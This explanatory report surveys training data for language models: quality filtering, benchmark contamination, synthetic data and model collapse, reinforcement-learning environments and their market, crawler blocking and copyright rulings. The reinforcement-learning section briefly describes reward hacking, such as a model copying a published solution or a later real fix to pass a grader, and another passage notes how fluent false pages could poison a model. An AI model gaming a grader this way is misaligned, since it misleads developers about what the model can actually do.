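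Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Keeping only pages rated 3 or higher reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, which they called FineWeb-Edu. They then trained two models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb and the other from FineWeb-Edu. The educational text raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of science questions, from 46% to 57%. The model trained on unfiltered FineWeb was still better at predicting Reddit posts and general web text. The filter had also cut back on pages about business, entertainment and travel.

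Two well-regarded methods of filtering training data can give very different results. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens from either their own dataset or FineWeb-Edu. Training on their dataset led to a score of 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 37.3% for FineWeb-Edu.

Microsoft's phi models are the best-known attempt to make up for small size with textbook-like data. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the 7-billion-parameter version of Phi-3 scored 69.9% on MMLU, ahead of Llama 3. It averaged 57.9 over 53 tasks, the highest of any model they listed, compared with 46.3 for Llama 3. Microsoft did not publish the training data, so the comparison cannot show how much of the lead came from curation.

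Better text has also improved image generators. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 largely on detailed captions that another model wrote for the images, and reported that these made it follow prompts more closely than the original web captions did.

### Leaked test questions

High scores may also come from test questions in the training data. Such questions circulate on the web, and a filter that favours questions with clear answers might collect them. The model would then reproduce memorised answers instead of working them out.

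Li and colleagues checked this for their own dataset. They searched for pages containing an MMLU question and at least one of its answer options, deleted the matching text and retrained the model. They did the same for HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the sensible continuation of a passage.

| Test | Score with the overlaps | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.8% | 52.7% |
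| HellaSwag | 77.9% | 78.4% |

The scores did not fall, so copied questions probably do not explain this dataset's advantage. But the search matched only wording, so it would miss paraphrased or translated questions. Nobody outside Microsoft can run the same check on phi's training data.

A dataset can also suit a test without containing any of its questions. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments and judged filters by test scores, so their final recipe was bound to favour text that helps with such tests. Nait Saada and colleagues went further and used the school science test itself as the pile of good examples, which produced higher scores on that test than any other pile. A model trained this way has learned something real, but its scores will overstate how much it has improved at other tasks.

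### The case for no filter

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked which data produces the best model when computing power is not limited. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from the raw text that Li and colleagues had released, then made five filtered versions of the sample.

| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
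| Common English words present | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Little repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All of these and similar rules (RefinedWeb) | 13% | 87 million |
| The same, plus deduplication and a quality classifier (DCLM-Baseline) | 2.1% | 14 million |

They then trained models of many sizes on each version, some for many epochs, and measured the loss on three collections of cleaner text. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text did worse than the rule-based versions, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text did better than all five filtered versions after enough training. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with a billion parameters trained on the unfiltered text. The English filter classified almost three-quarters of that text as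 not English, though the test collections were in English.

Mohri and colleagues then took extra web pages, shuffled the words in each one and mixed them into the original sample. With enough training, a model of 330 million parameters did better with most of these mixtures than with the original sample alone. Shuffled text still shows which words tend to occur together, such as "France" and "Paris", and a large enough model can apparently learn from that without becoming worse at normal word order. Strings of random letters mostly did not help, but they did less harm to larger models.

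This tolerance has a limit that matters for poisoning. A model can distinguish shuffled text from normal text, but nothing about a fluent page stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen marks it as false. The team expects that enough such pages would teach a model the error. They searched the web sample for pages bearing on MMLU questions in four subjects and found at least ten times as many that supported the correct answer as contradicted it. But the search covered only existing web pages, and an attacker would add the kind of false page that is rare among them.

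### Why both findings can be true

The two sets of experiments put the model in opposite situations. In one of Li and colleagues' standard tests, the model trains on 138 billion tokens chosen from 7.85 trillion. That is less than 2% of the available text, so every poor page the filter keeps takes the place of a better one. A developer with limited computing power therefore wants the most valuable tokens.

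Mohri and colleagues had enough compute to train their models on all the data many times. Including a poor page therefore didn't displace a better one, and discarding it only left less to learn from. Their strictest filter left 14 million tokens. The older estimate caps the value of repeated training at 16.4 times that of a single pass, so those tokens could never be worth more than about 230 million fresh ones. When data is limited, any page the model can learn from is worth keeping, if the model is large enough that the page doesn't make it worse.

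The strictest filter left so few distinct tokens that the test might have been unfair to that dataset. The team therefore repeated it with 100 million tokens of text filtered just as strictly, and the unfiltered sample still performed better.

Real developers are somewhere between the two situations. DCLM-Baseline, the dataset that Li and colleagues built, has 3.8 trillion tokens, which is plenty for a model with 7 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, so its developer has to loosen the filter, repeat the text or find other data.

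### How far the extrapolation reaches

With larger samples, models had to train much longer before the unfiltered text gave better results than the RefinedWeb version. A billion-parameter model needed about one epoch on 670 million tokens, about three on 2 billion, and about ten on 10 billion. A sample 15 times larger therefore required about 150 times as many training tokens. A model with 80 million parameters never reached that point on the largest sample.

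Mohri and colleagues used this pattern to estimate how much training compute it would take before the whole collection of 240 trillion tokens was better left unfiltered. They made one estimate assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and another assuming four epochs, and both came to about 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

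The agreement between the two estimates offers limited reassurance, because each implies a model unlike any yet trained. Under the usual rule that training takes 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, the four-epoch estimate implies a model with roughly 170 trillion parameters. The other implies about 17 trillion parameters and about 40 epochs. Studies of repeated text also suggest that large models tolerate repetition less well than small ones.

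The largest sample in the experiments was also 24,000 times smaller than the full collection. By the same rule, training the billion-parameter model for ten epochs on that sample took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the estimate of 10³⁰ extends the trend more than a billionfold in computing. Duplicates are common in the full collection but rare in a small random sample. On the larger samples, the team compared the unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb, so the estimate doesn't show when unfiltered text would overtake a dataset chosen by a classifier. The small experiments are good evidence that filters become less useful as computing grows relative to data, but 10³⁰ is a rough guess at the computing needed for unfiltered text to overtake RefinedWeb.

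### A scaling law with a quality term

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add data quality to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D^b × Q^c)

Q is 1 for clean data and falls towards 0 as the data gets worse. To fit the constants, the team damaged a known share of the training examples and set Q to the share left intact. For ordinary next-token prediction, they replaced half the tokens in each damaged example with random ones. They trained 63 small models on 100 million to 10 billion tokens, with up to half of the examples damaged, and estimated b at 0.396 and c at 0.401. With 10 billion tokens, the data term is 0.159 if all the examples are clean and 0.209 if half are damaged.

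The effect of damaged data depends on the ratio of c to b, because the law can be rewritten with an effective amount of data, D × Q^(c/b). Here c/b is almost exactly 1, so 10 billion tokens with half the examples damaged are equivalent to about 5 billion clean ones, and the damaged half adds almost nothing. The team concludes that models are robust to moderate damage because c is well below 1, but this leaves out b. In a second task, translating English into German, c was 0.173 and b was 0.250. Half-damaged data was equivalent to about 62% as much clean data, so models did learn something from the damaged sentences. For that task, though, the team blanked out words instead of replacing them with wrong ones.

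The quality-aware law discounts poor data equally at every model size. Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that the discount should shrink as models grow, but the law was fitted to only one small model per task, which could not have revealed this. Artificial noise also doesn't correspond in any simple way to the quality of a web page. A developer can count damaged examples in an experiment, but has no agreed method for deciding whether a page of celebrity news has a Q of 0.9 or 0.3.

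### How much of the yearly gain comes from data?

Each year, developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece by Epoch AI's Anson Ho, collects estimates of this gain that range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, including their margins of error. Ho's own guess, which includes post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He suspects that most of the gain came from better data, and doubts that new model designs and training methods can account for it. At 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not very different.

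The most direct test is *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website. The researchers took a public dataset and a public training recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, newer data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The equivalent yearly factors are about 1.5 for data and 1.24 for recipes. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, data accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain.

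The gains from better data and a better training recipe are harder to separate than those figures suggest. If they were independent, the newest data and recipe together would be 44 times as efficient as the oldest. The measured combined gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, so the two gains must overlap. The test scores came from ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, the kind of test that modern data filters favour. The runs were also tiny, with about one sixty-thousandth of the computing used to train Chinchilla. The researchers expect cleaner data to matter less for larger models, and note that many improvements in model design help only at large scale, where they keep very long training runs stable.

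Two other writers reach similar conclusions by argument. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), points out that Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2 with almost the same design. He attributes this to a larger dataset that is closer to the abilities people test. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer (the design behind almost all current language models), have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. That is about 30% a year, close to the 24% measured for recipes.

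*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead attributes 72% of the gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing, to the move from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer. Most of the rest came from training on more data per parameter, following Chinchilla, which is a gain from the amount of data rather than its quality. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, so as developers build bigger models, the effect of a single old invention can look like steady yearly progress. But Ho notes that the study extrapolates across five orders of magnitude in computing and does not measure what better data contributed.

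Studies that compare existing models cannot show how much better data helps, because they do not separate data quality from other factors. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes 60% to 95% of past gains to more computing and training data, and 5% to 40% to new algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that scale alone more than accounts for the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. For small models, where efficiency matters more, it divides the gain about equally between progress shared across the industry and methods particular to one company. Either could include better data.

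The estimate of two-thirds is based on one small experiment and applies only to pretraining. The researchers who ran the experiment say that many of the gains of the past two years have come from reinforcement learning, which uses a different kind of data.

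## Can synthetic data and purpose-made tasks replace human text?

A developer who runs short of human text can make more training material by having a model rewrite human-written documents, write new ones from prompts, or practise on tasks that a program scores. Each method gets its information from a different source, and that source limits how far the method can replace human text.

### Rewriting existing documents

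In rewriting, a developer gives a model a web page and asks for the same content in another form, such as questions and answers. The facts still come from the page, but the new wording can make them easier to learn. For example, a repair guide might mention once that a gear hub needs oil twice a year. A rewrite can turn this into a question, or into an arithmetic problem about how many times the hub needs oil in five years. Each version gives the model being trained something different to predict.

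In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested many kinds of rewriting. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half from FineWeb's most educational pages and half from rewrites of such pages by a one-billion-parameter model. The scores below are averages over 12 tests.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb's most educational pages alone | 11.82 |
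| DCLM, the best web dataset they tried | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half rewritten as frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as mathematical word problems | 15.31 |

The word problems beat the best web text by 1.54 points and the pages they came from by about 3.5. Pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia scored only 13.14, so tidier prose alone did not beat good web text. One of the 12 tests consists of school mathematics problems, and several others consist of questions about a passage or table, so some of the gain may come from practice with the test format.

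A rewriter 27 times larger produced slightly worse training data, scoring 14.76. If the gain came from the rewriter's knowledge, the larger one should have done better. *BeyondWeb* (2025), by a group that sells data curation, also reports that a better rewriter does not reliably produce better data.

Niklaus and colleagues showed that rewritten tokens can be more useful than ordinary ones, but they had plenty of web text and so did not test whether rewriting can make a small corpus go further. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tests this directly. A model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 4.1 points higher when trained on a small human corpus plus synthetic text based on it than when trained on repeated passes over the corpus alone. After fine-tuning on worked examples, the lead was still 3.7 points. Producing the synthetic text took about a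 fifth of the total computing.

Developers usually keep the original documents in the training mix. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), every training batch combines a stream of only real documents with a synthetic stream, which contains each original document along with several rewrites of it. The developer sets each stream's share of the batch and limits the number of passes over the real stream, while the synthetic stream can repeat indefinitely.

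### Writing new text from prompts

A developer can also give a model only a short prompt, such as a topic and an audience, and ask for a textbook chapter. The chapter may explain the facts better than any existing page, but those facts can come only from the prompt and what the model learned in training. Developers mainly use such text to pass knowledge from a strong model to a weaker one. This process, called distillation, causes disputes when the strong model belongs to a rival. It can also pass on the strong model's unwanted traits.

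Generated text works well for narrow purposes. TinyStories is a 470-million-token set of children's stories generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters can write simple, coherent English after training on it.

Synthetic data has done less well as a general replacement for web text. Niklaus and colleagues also trained their model on two existing synthetic collections, Cosmopedia and SYNTH, which scored 10.33 and 10.03. The best web text scored 13.77, more than 3 points above either. Both collections still beat FineWeb's least educational pages, which scored 8.83. Microsoft's phi models, trained on unpublished textbook-like data, may be an exception.

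### Model collapse

Some model-written text ends up on the web, where developers collect it to train new models, which then write more. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a chain of language models, each on text from the one before. They found a pattern they called model collapse, in which later models lost the rarer kinds of text first, and eventually their output became repetitive and then nonsensical.

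We can see how it happens with a bell curve whose variance, a measure of its spread, is 1. We draw 100 random values from the curve and fit a new curve to them, using their average as its centre and their average squared distance from that centre as its variance. We then draw 100 values from the new curve and fit another curve to those values alone.

The fitted centre is the point with the smallest average squared distance from the 100 values. Distances measured from it are therefore slightly too short, and on average:

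new variance = (1 − 1/100) × old variance

The expected variance falls by 1% each generation, so after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. A few runs that stay wide raise this average, and the median run keeps only about 13%. The centre also drifts, because each generation is based on the previous curve, with no correction towards the original.

Rare subjects in text can disappear in a similar way. If one document in 200 is about beekeeping, a random sample of 100 documents has a 61% chance of containing none. A model trained only on a sample with none learns nothing about beekeeping, and neither do later models trained only on its output.

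### Replacing data or adding to it

In the bell-curve example, each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers keep the old data. They trained chains of small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, and each model generated a new dataset as large as the original. When the new dataset replaced the old one, the loss rose with each generation. When the team added it to all the earlier data, the loss stayed level or fell.

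They also proved a version of this result for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Suppose each round adds one batch of model-written data. By round *i*, the newest batch is 1/*i* of the whole, and the squared error it adds is proportional to 1/*i*². The total error is therefore at most π²/6 (about 1.64) times the error from the first round, however many rounds there are.

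| What each model trains on | Squared error after 100 rounds (first model = 1) |
|---|---|
| Only the newest model-written data | 100 |
| Only the newest model-written data, in a growing amount | About 5.2, and still rising |
| The original data and all model-written data so far | At most 1.64 |

The middle row shows that more data is not enough if the original data is removed. The guarantee also covers only linear models. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, adding data greatly slowed the damage but did not stop it. Later generators still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

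Later theory is less reassuring. In the linear setting of *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), poor-quality synthetic data creates a minimum error that more data of the same mix cannot reduce. This minimum is at least proportional to the square of the synthetic share, so halving that share could cut it to a quarter. *Model non-collapse* (2025) cites a separate proof that a chain of models trained on accumulating data eventually degenerates if no fresh human data is added.

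Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a chain avoids collapse if the error stays below some limit. *Strong Model Collapse* counts a model as collapsed if extra data stops improving it, so the same model can avoid collapse under the first definition and still collapse under the second. *Position* (2025) adds that researchers have misread an early result. It showed that keeping the human share above some minimum is enough to prevent endless decline, but not that it is necessary.

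Accumulation is much closer to how developers build real corpora. Common Crawl keeps its old archives, and developers such as the Olmo 3 team train on them alongside newer ones. People also keep writing, and developers filter what they collect, neither of which happens in the simplest chains. A sudden collapse therefore looks unlikely, but a plateau is harder to rule out. Old archives don't cover recent events, so developers also need new pages, many of which are model-written.

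### How much of the web is model-written?

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how much new text online is AI-generated. The researchers took monthly samples of English pages from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025, using the oldest saved copy of each page. They ran each page's longest paragraph through Pangram, a commercial detector. By mid-2025, it classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, which includes human drafts edited by a model.

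More recent figures for new text are less direct. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing in just over a third of the pages in a July 2026 crawl that were dated after ChatGPT's release. However, those pages span almost four years, and Pew notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a higher figure from the marketing agency Graphite, which found that the share of online news articles, blog posts and listicles written mainly by AI had stayed near 50% for more than a year.

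The share among all pages, old and new, is lower but rising quickly. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from 5.1 million Common Crawl pages, that 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

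Detectors of machine-written text make many mistakes on individual pages. Visokay and colleagues tested their detectors on pages crawled before 2022, nearly all of which must be human-written. Their main detector, a free version of Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. On text known to be machine-written, it caught about 72% in English and 36% in other languages. A newer commercial version wrongly flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages but still missed about 29% of the machine-written text in other languages.

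Researchers can correct for known error rates. In its simplest form, the correction is:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version, with separate false alarm rates for different kinds of page. Their estimate for English pages is 33%, but Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in only 10% of English pages a month earlier, using the same archive and free detector. Correcting that 10% for a 1% false alarm rate and a 72% detection rate raises it only to about 13%. Bestvater and colleagues probably used a stricter cut-off, since they flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. They also seem to have kept very short pages, which Visokay and colleagues excluded. It is unclear whether these differences explain the whole gap.

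None of these studies measures how much model-written text remains after a developer filters the web. Quality classifiers may well let it through, because some give higher scores to pages that resemble a chatbot's helpful answers.

### Tasks that a program can check

In the third method, the model learns from its own attempts. The developer supplies a task, an environment where the model can act, and a grader that scores the result. For a coding task, the environment might be a copy of a program with a bug, and the grader might be a set of tests that the repaired program must pass.

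In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task many times, and the training signal for each attempt is its score minus the average score. If 16 of 64 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success gets 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If all the attempts pass or all fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing.

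This method can give the model information that no text contained, because the grader checks whether a new attempt worked. The information arrives slowly, since a pass or fail carries at most one bit. The model must also succeed occasionally before it can improve. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, and several wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% to 3% of the time. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success. A model usually gets that initial ability from pretraining on human text, so these tasks do not remove the need for it.

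Training on purpose-made tasks can produce large gains. In its January 2025 preprint *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described training a pretrained model by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong mathematics students in American schools, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The questions were public before DeepSeek released the pretrained model, so its training data may have included them, but that would have helped the starting score too.

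The evidence is less direct at larger scale. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that all the gains over 18 months came from post-training. This is an analyst's account without a controlled comparison.

### Where automatic checking is weak

Checking works best in mathematics, where a program can compare a final answer with the correct one, and in code, where it can run tests. Even in these fields, passing the check does not prove that the work is good. For example, many fixes to a program can pass the same tests, and some make the program much harder to maintain. One person whom Barber and Denain interviewed said that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that the skills learned from them transfer less well to other abilities.

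The interviewees' main worry about quality was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model might search for a published solution, or look through a project's later versions and copy the real fix. Developers often need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes.

Most office work has no simple test of success. A program can check whether a spreadsheet total is right, but not whether a slide presentation is persuasive. For tasks like the presentation, experts write a rubric, or list of marking criteria, and another model often marks the work, so the score depends on the judgement of both. One researcher also told Barber and Denain that many of the website copies built for models to practise on have too many bugs to be useful.

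Skills learned on one set of tasks may also fail to carry over to others. A product manager at Scale AI, a large data supplier, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that some generalisation happens but that there are "fundamental limitations". If he is right, developers will need tasks for many kinds of work. Public tests, which often serve as models for training tasks, still cover little of that work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 occupations have at least one task covered by five or more test questions. Mercor sells training data, so it benefits from pointing out the gap.

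### The market for experts and environments

Developers buy both expert judgement and ready-made environments. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes an emergency physician who asks a model realistic medical questions and corrects misleading or unsafe answers. She works through Mercor, whose experts write rubrics and grade answers against them. Some earn hundreds of dollars an hour. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook valued this market at $17 billion or more.

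Barber and Denain collected typical prices for environments and tasks:

| What the developer buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supply contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

Exclusive use of a task costs four to five times as much as non-exclusive use. The task can still cost less than the computing spent on it, which Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates at about $2,400 per task. A cheap task with a faulty grader may therefore waste more money on computing than it saves on the purchase.

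The older suppliers began by hiring people to label data and now sell environments too. One of them, Surge, had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025). Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarises a report by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from AI model developers, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March.

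Newer companies specialise in environments. Fleet, which sells copies of applications such as Salesforce and Excel, has been valued at $750 million, according to Palazzolo in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*. Mercor bought another, Deeptune, in July 2026, as Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. Developers also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

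Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. For comparison, they cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

American suppliers also sell to Chinese developers. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. That figure covers all the suppliers' services, and there is no separate estimate for environments.

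Much of what these suppliers sell still begins as human work. To make coding tasks, they spend heavily on companies' code repositories, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*. Each repository's history records the bugs that engineers found and how they fixed them. A supplier can restore the code from before a fix and have the model repair it.

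## Which data may developers use, and who is closing access to it?

Much of the text that developers train on belongs to someone, and since 2023 many owners have barred AI crawlers from their sites. Some now sell access, and others have sued. The bans are fairly easy to count, but it is harder to say what the law allows because American courts have decided only a few cases and Europe's highest court has not yet ruled on training.

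### How much of the web has closed

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large audit of the rules websites set for the use of their data. It covered about 14,000 web domains behind three public training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, all built from Common Crawl. Nearly 4,000 were the largest sources in the three corpora, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The team tracked each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024, using old copies from the Internet Archive.

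A token counted as restricted if its domain fully blocked at least one crawler run by a listed AI developer or web archive. The restricted share of the three corpora rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google introduced separate names for AI crawling, which let site owners block it specifically.

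Any single developer faced fewer restrictions than these figures suggest. Among C4's largest domains, sites holding 25.9% of the tokens blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic's and 4.1% for Meta's. Terms of service were much stricter, with some restriction on 45% to 55% of all tokens. A site's terms often conflicted with its robots.txt file and might forbid what the file allowed, but most crawlers never read the terms.

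Later counts are of sites rather than tokens, and mostly of news sites. *How Many News Websites Block AI Crawlers* (Fletcher, 2024) found that 48% of the leading news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI at the end of 2023. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 79% of almost 100 top British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler in January 2026. A similar count in February 2024 found that 61 of 106 sites (58%) blocked an AI crawler.

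The figure of 79% comes from BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025*, which also gives rates for individual crawlers:

| Name in robots.txt | What the block covers | News sites blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Common Crawl's public archive | 75% |
| ClaudeBot | Training by Anthropic | 69% |
| GPTBot | Training by OpenAI | 62% |
| Google-Extended | Training of Google's Gemini models | 46% |
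| ChatGPT-User | Pages that ChatGPT fetches during a conversation | 40% |
| Perplexity-User | Pages that Perplexity fetches during a conversation | 17% |

Most of the web is still open to AI crawlers. Thunderbit, a company that sells scraping software, read the robots.txt files of 7,248 of the world's 10,000 most popular sites in 2026 and found that 20.3% blocked at least one AI crawler. The rate was 47% for news organisations, with 88% in Germany, 80% in France and none in Russia.

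Blocking on this scale barely affects how soon developers run out of text. If training sets keep growing at their past rate of 2.4 times a year, losing 7% of the stock brings the date forward by about a month, and losing half brings it forward by less than ten months.

The restrictions have a larger effect on what kind of text remains. By April 2024, nearly 45% of the news tokens from the largest domains were fully restricted, up from 3% a year earlier. A developer who respects the restrictions therefore gets less news and forum discussion, and proportionally more text from shops and company websites.

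### Why blocking does not reach existing copies

A robots.txt file covers only future visits to one site. If a newspaper blocks Common Crawl today, its articles stay in the older archives, which developers still use. News publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft say that one dataset based on Common Crawl held over two million documents from nytimes.com, according to Qubit's *Nyilvánosságra került, hogy egy Microsoft-vezető szerint az AI-modellek lopásra épülnek* (2026). The newspaper also does not control the robots.txt files of syndication partners that republish its articles or of forums where readers paste them.

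Some publishers are trying to close these routes too. By June 2026, 340 local news outlets were blocking the Internet Archive (Bode, 2026, *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*). Publishers fear that AI companies will collect their articles from the archive, but blocking it also leaves gaps in the historical record of local news.

Publishers that start blocking crawlers late can still keep new articles out, if the crawlers obey. Chatbots increasingly fetch current pages to answer questions (a method called retrieval), so their operators have to keep returning to publishers' sites. Anthony Katsur, head of IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, told publishers in January 2026 that it was never too late to block. He also said that many robots.txt files contain typos that may stop them working.

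Google is the hardest company to block. A publisher can use Google-Extended to refuse training for Gemini, but this does not keep its articles out of the AI summaries above Google's search results. To keep them out, it would have to block Google's search crawler, which would also remove it from the search results.

### Selling access

Most licensing contracts are secret, so the known sums come from press reports. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. It put Amazon's 2025 deal with The New York Times at $20 million to $25 million a year. Reuters put Google's deal with Reddit at about $60 million a year. Developers pay much more to Mercor and other suppliers of purpose-made data.

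A site too small to negotiate a contract can try to charge crawlers for each visit. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites, began testing such a system in 2025. When a crawler asks for a page, the server answers with a price and the standard web code for "payment required". To get the page, the crawler must repeat the request with an agreement to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the site.

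Machine-readable licences state terms but don't enforce them. Under Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in 2025, a site's robots.txt file points to a second file listing the uses the owner allows and their prices. The server must still block crawlers whose operators haven't paid. IAB Tech Lab is working on a stricter system in which AI companies would reach articles only through a controlled connection. Google, Microsoft and Meta joined a working group on it, but Anthony Katsur, IAB Tech Lab's chief executive, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded.

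Owners of large, frequently updated archives gain the most from these arrangements. The hobbyist with a page on gear hubs might earn a few cents a year at a cent a visit. Reddit is paid for posts that its users wrote. Some publishers hesitate to block crawlers at all because chatbots send them readers, as one publisher told Digiday.

Paid access also favours developers with money and those who collected their data before sites began blocking crawlers. Longpre and colleagues warn that closing access to web data will hurt academic and non-commercial researchers as well as companies. Many of these researchers depend on Common Crawl, but more news sites block its crawler than OpenAI's.

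### What American judges have said about training

In the United States, whether a developer needs a licence depends mostly on fair use, a rule that lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances, such as quoting a novel in a review. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The outcome usually depends on whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose, and whether it takes sales from the owner.

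In June 2025, two federal judges in California applied this test to chatbots in lawsuits that authors had brought against Anthropic and Meta. Both judges ruled for the companies on training, but for different reasons.

Judge William Alsup called Anthropic's training "quintessentially transformative" and held that it did not produce substitutes for the authors' books, according to Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026). He also accepted the company's scanning of printed books it had bought. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm. He warned that AI training would not be fair use "in many circumstances", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence* reports.

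Chhabria's main worry was market dilution. A model trained on romance novels might never copy one, but it could help people produce so many new romances that human authors sell fewer books. Neither decision binds other courts, but if other judges accept this theory and authors can prove the harm, a developer could lose even when its model never reproduces a protected sentence.

### Pirated copies and the $1.5 billion settlement

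Alsup treated the source of the books as a separate question. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from shadow libraries, websites that offer copyrighted books without permission. He found that keeping these copies in a permanent library was not fair use, whether or not the company ever trained on them. He ordered a trial on the pirated copies, but Anthropic settled before it began.

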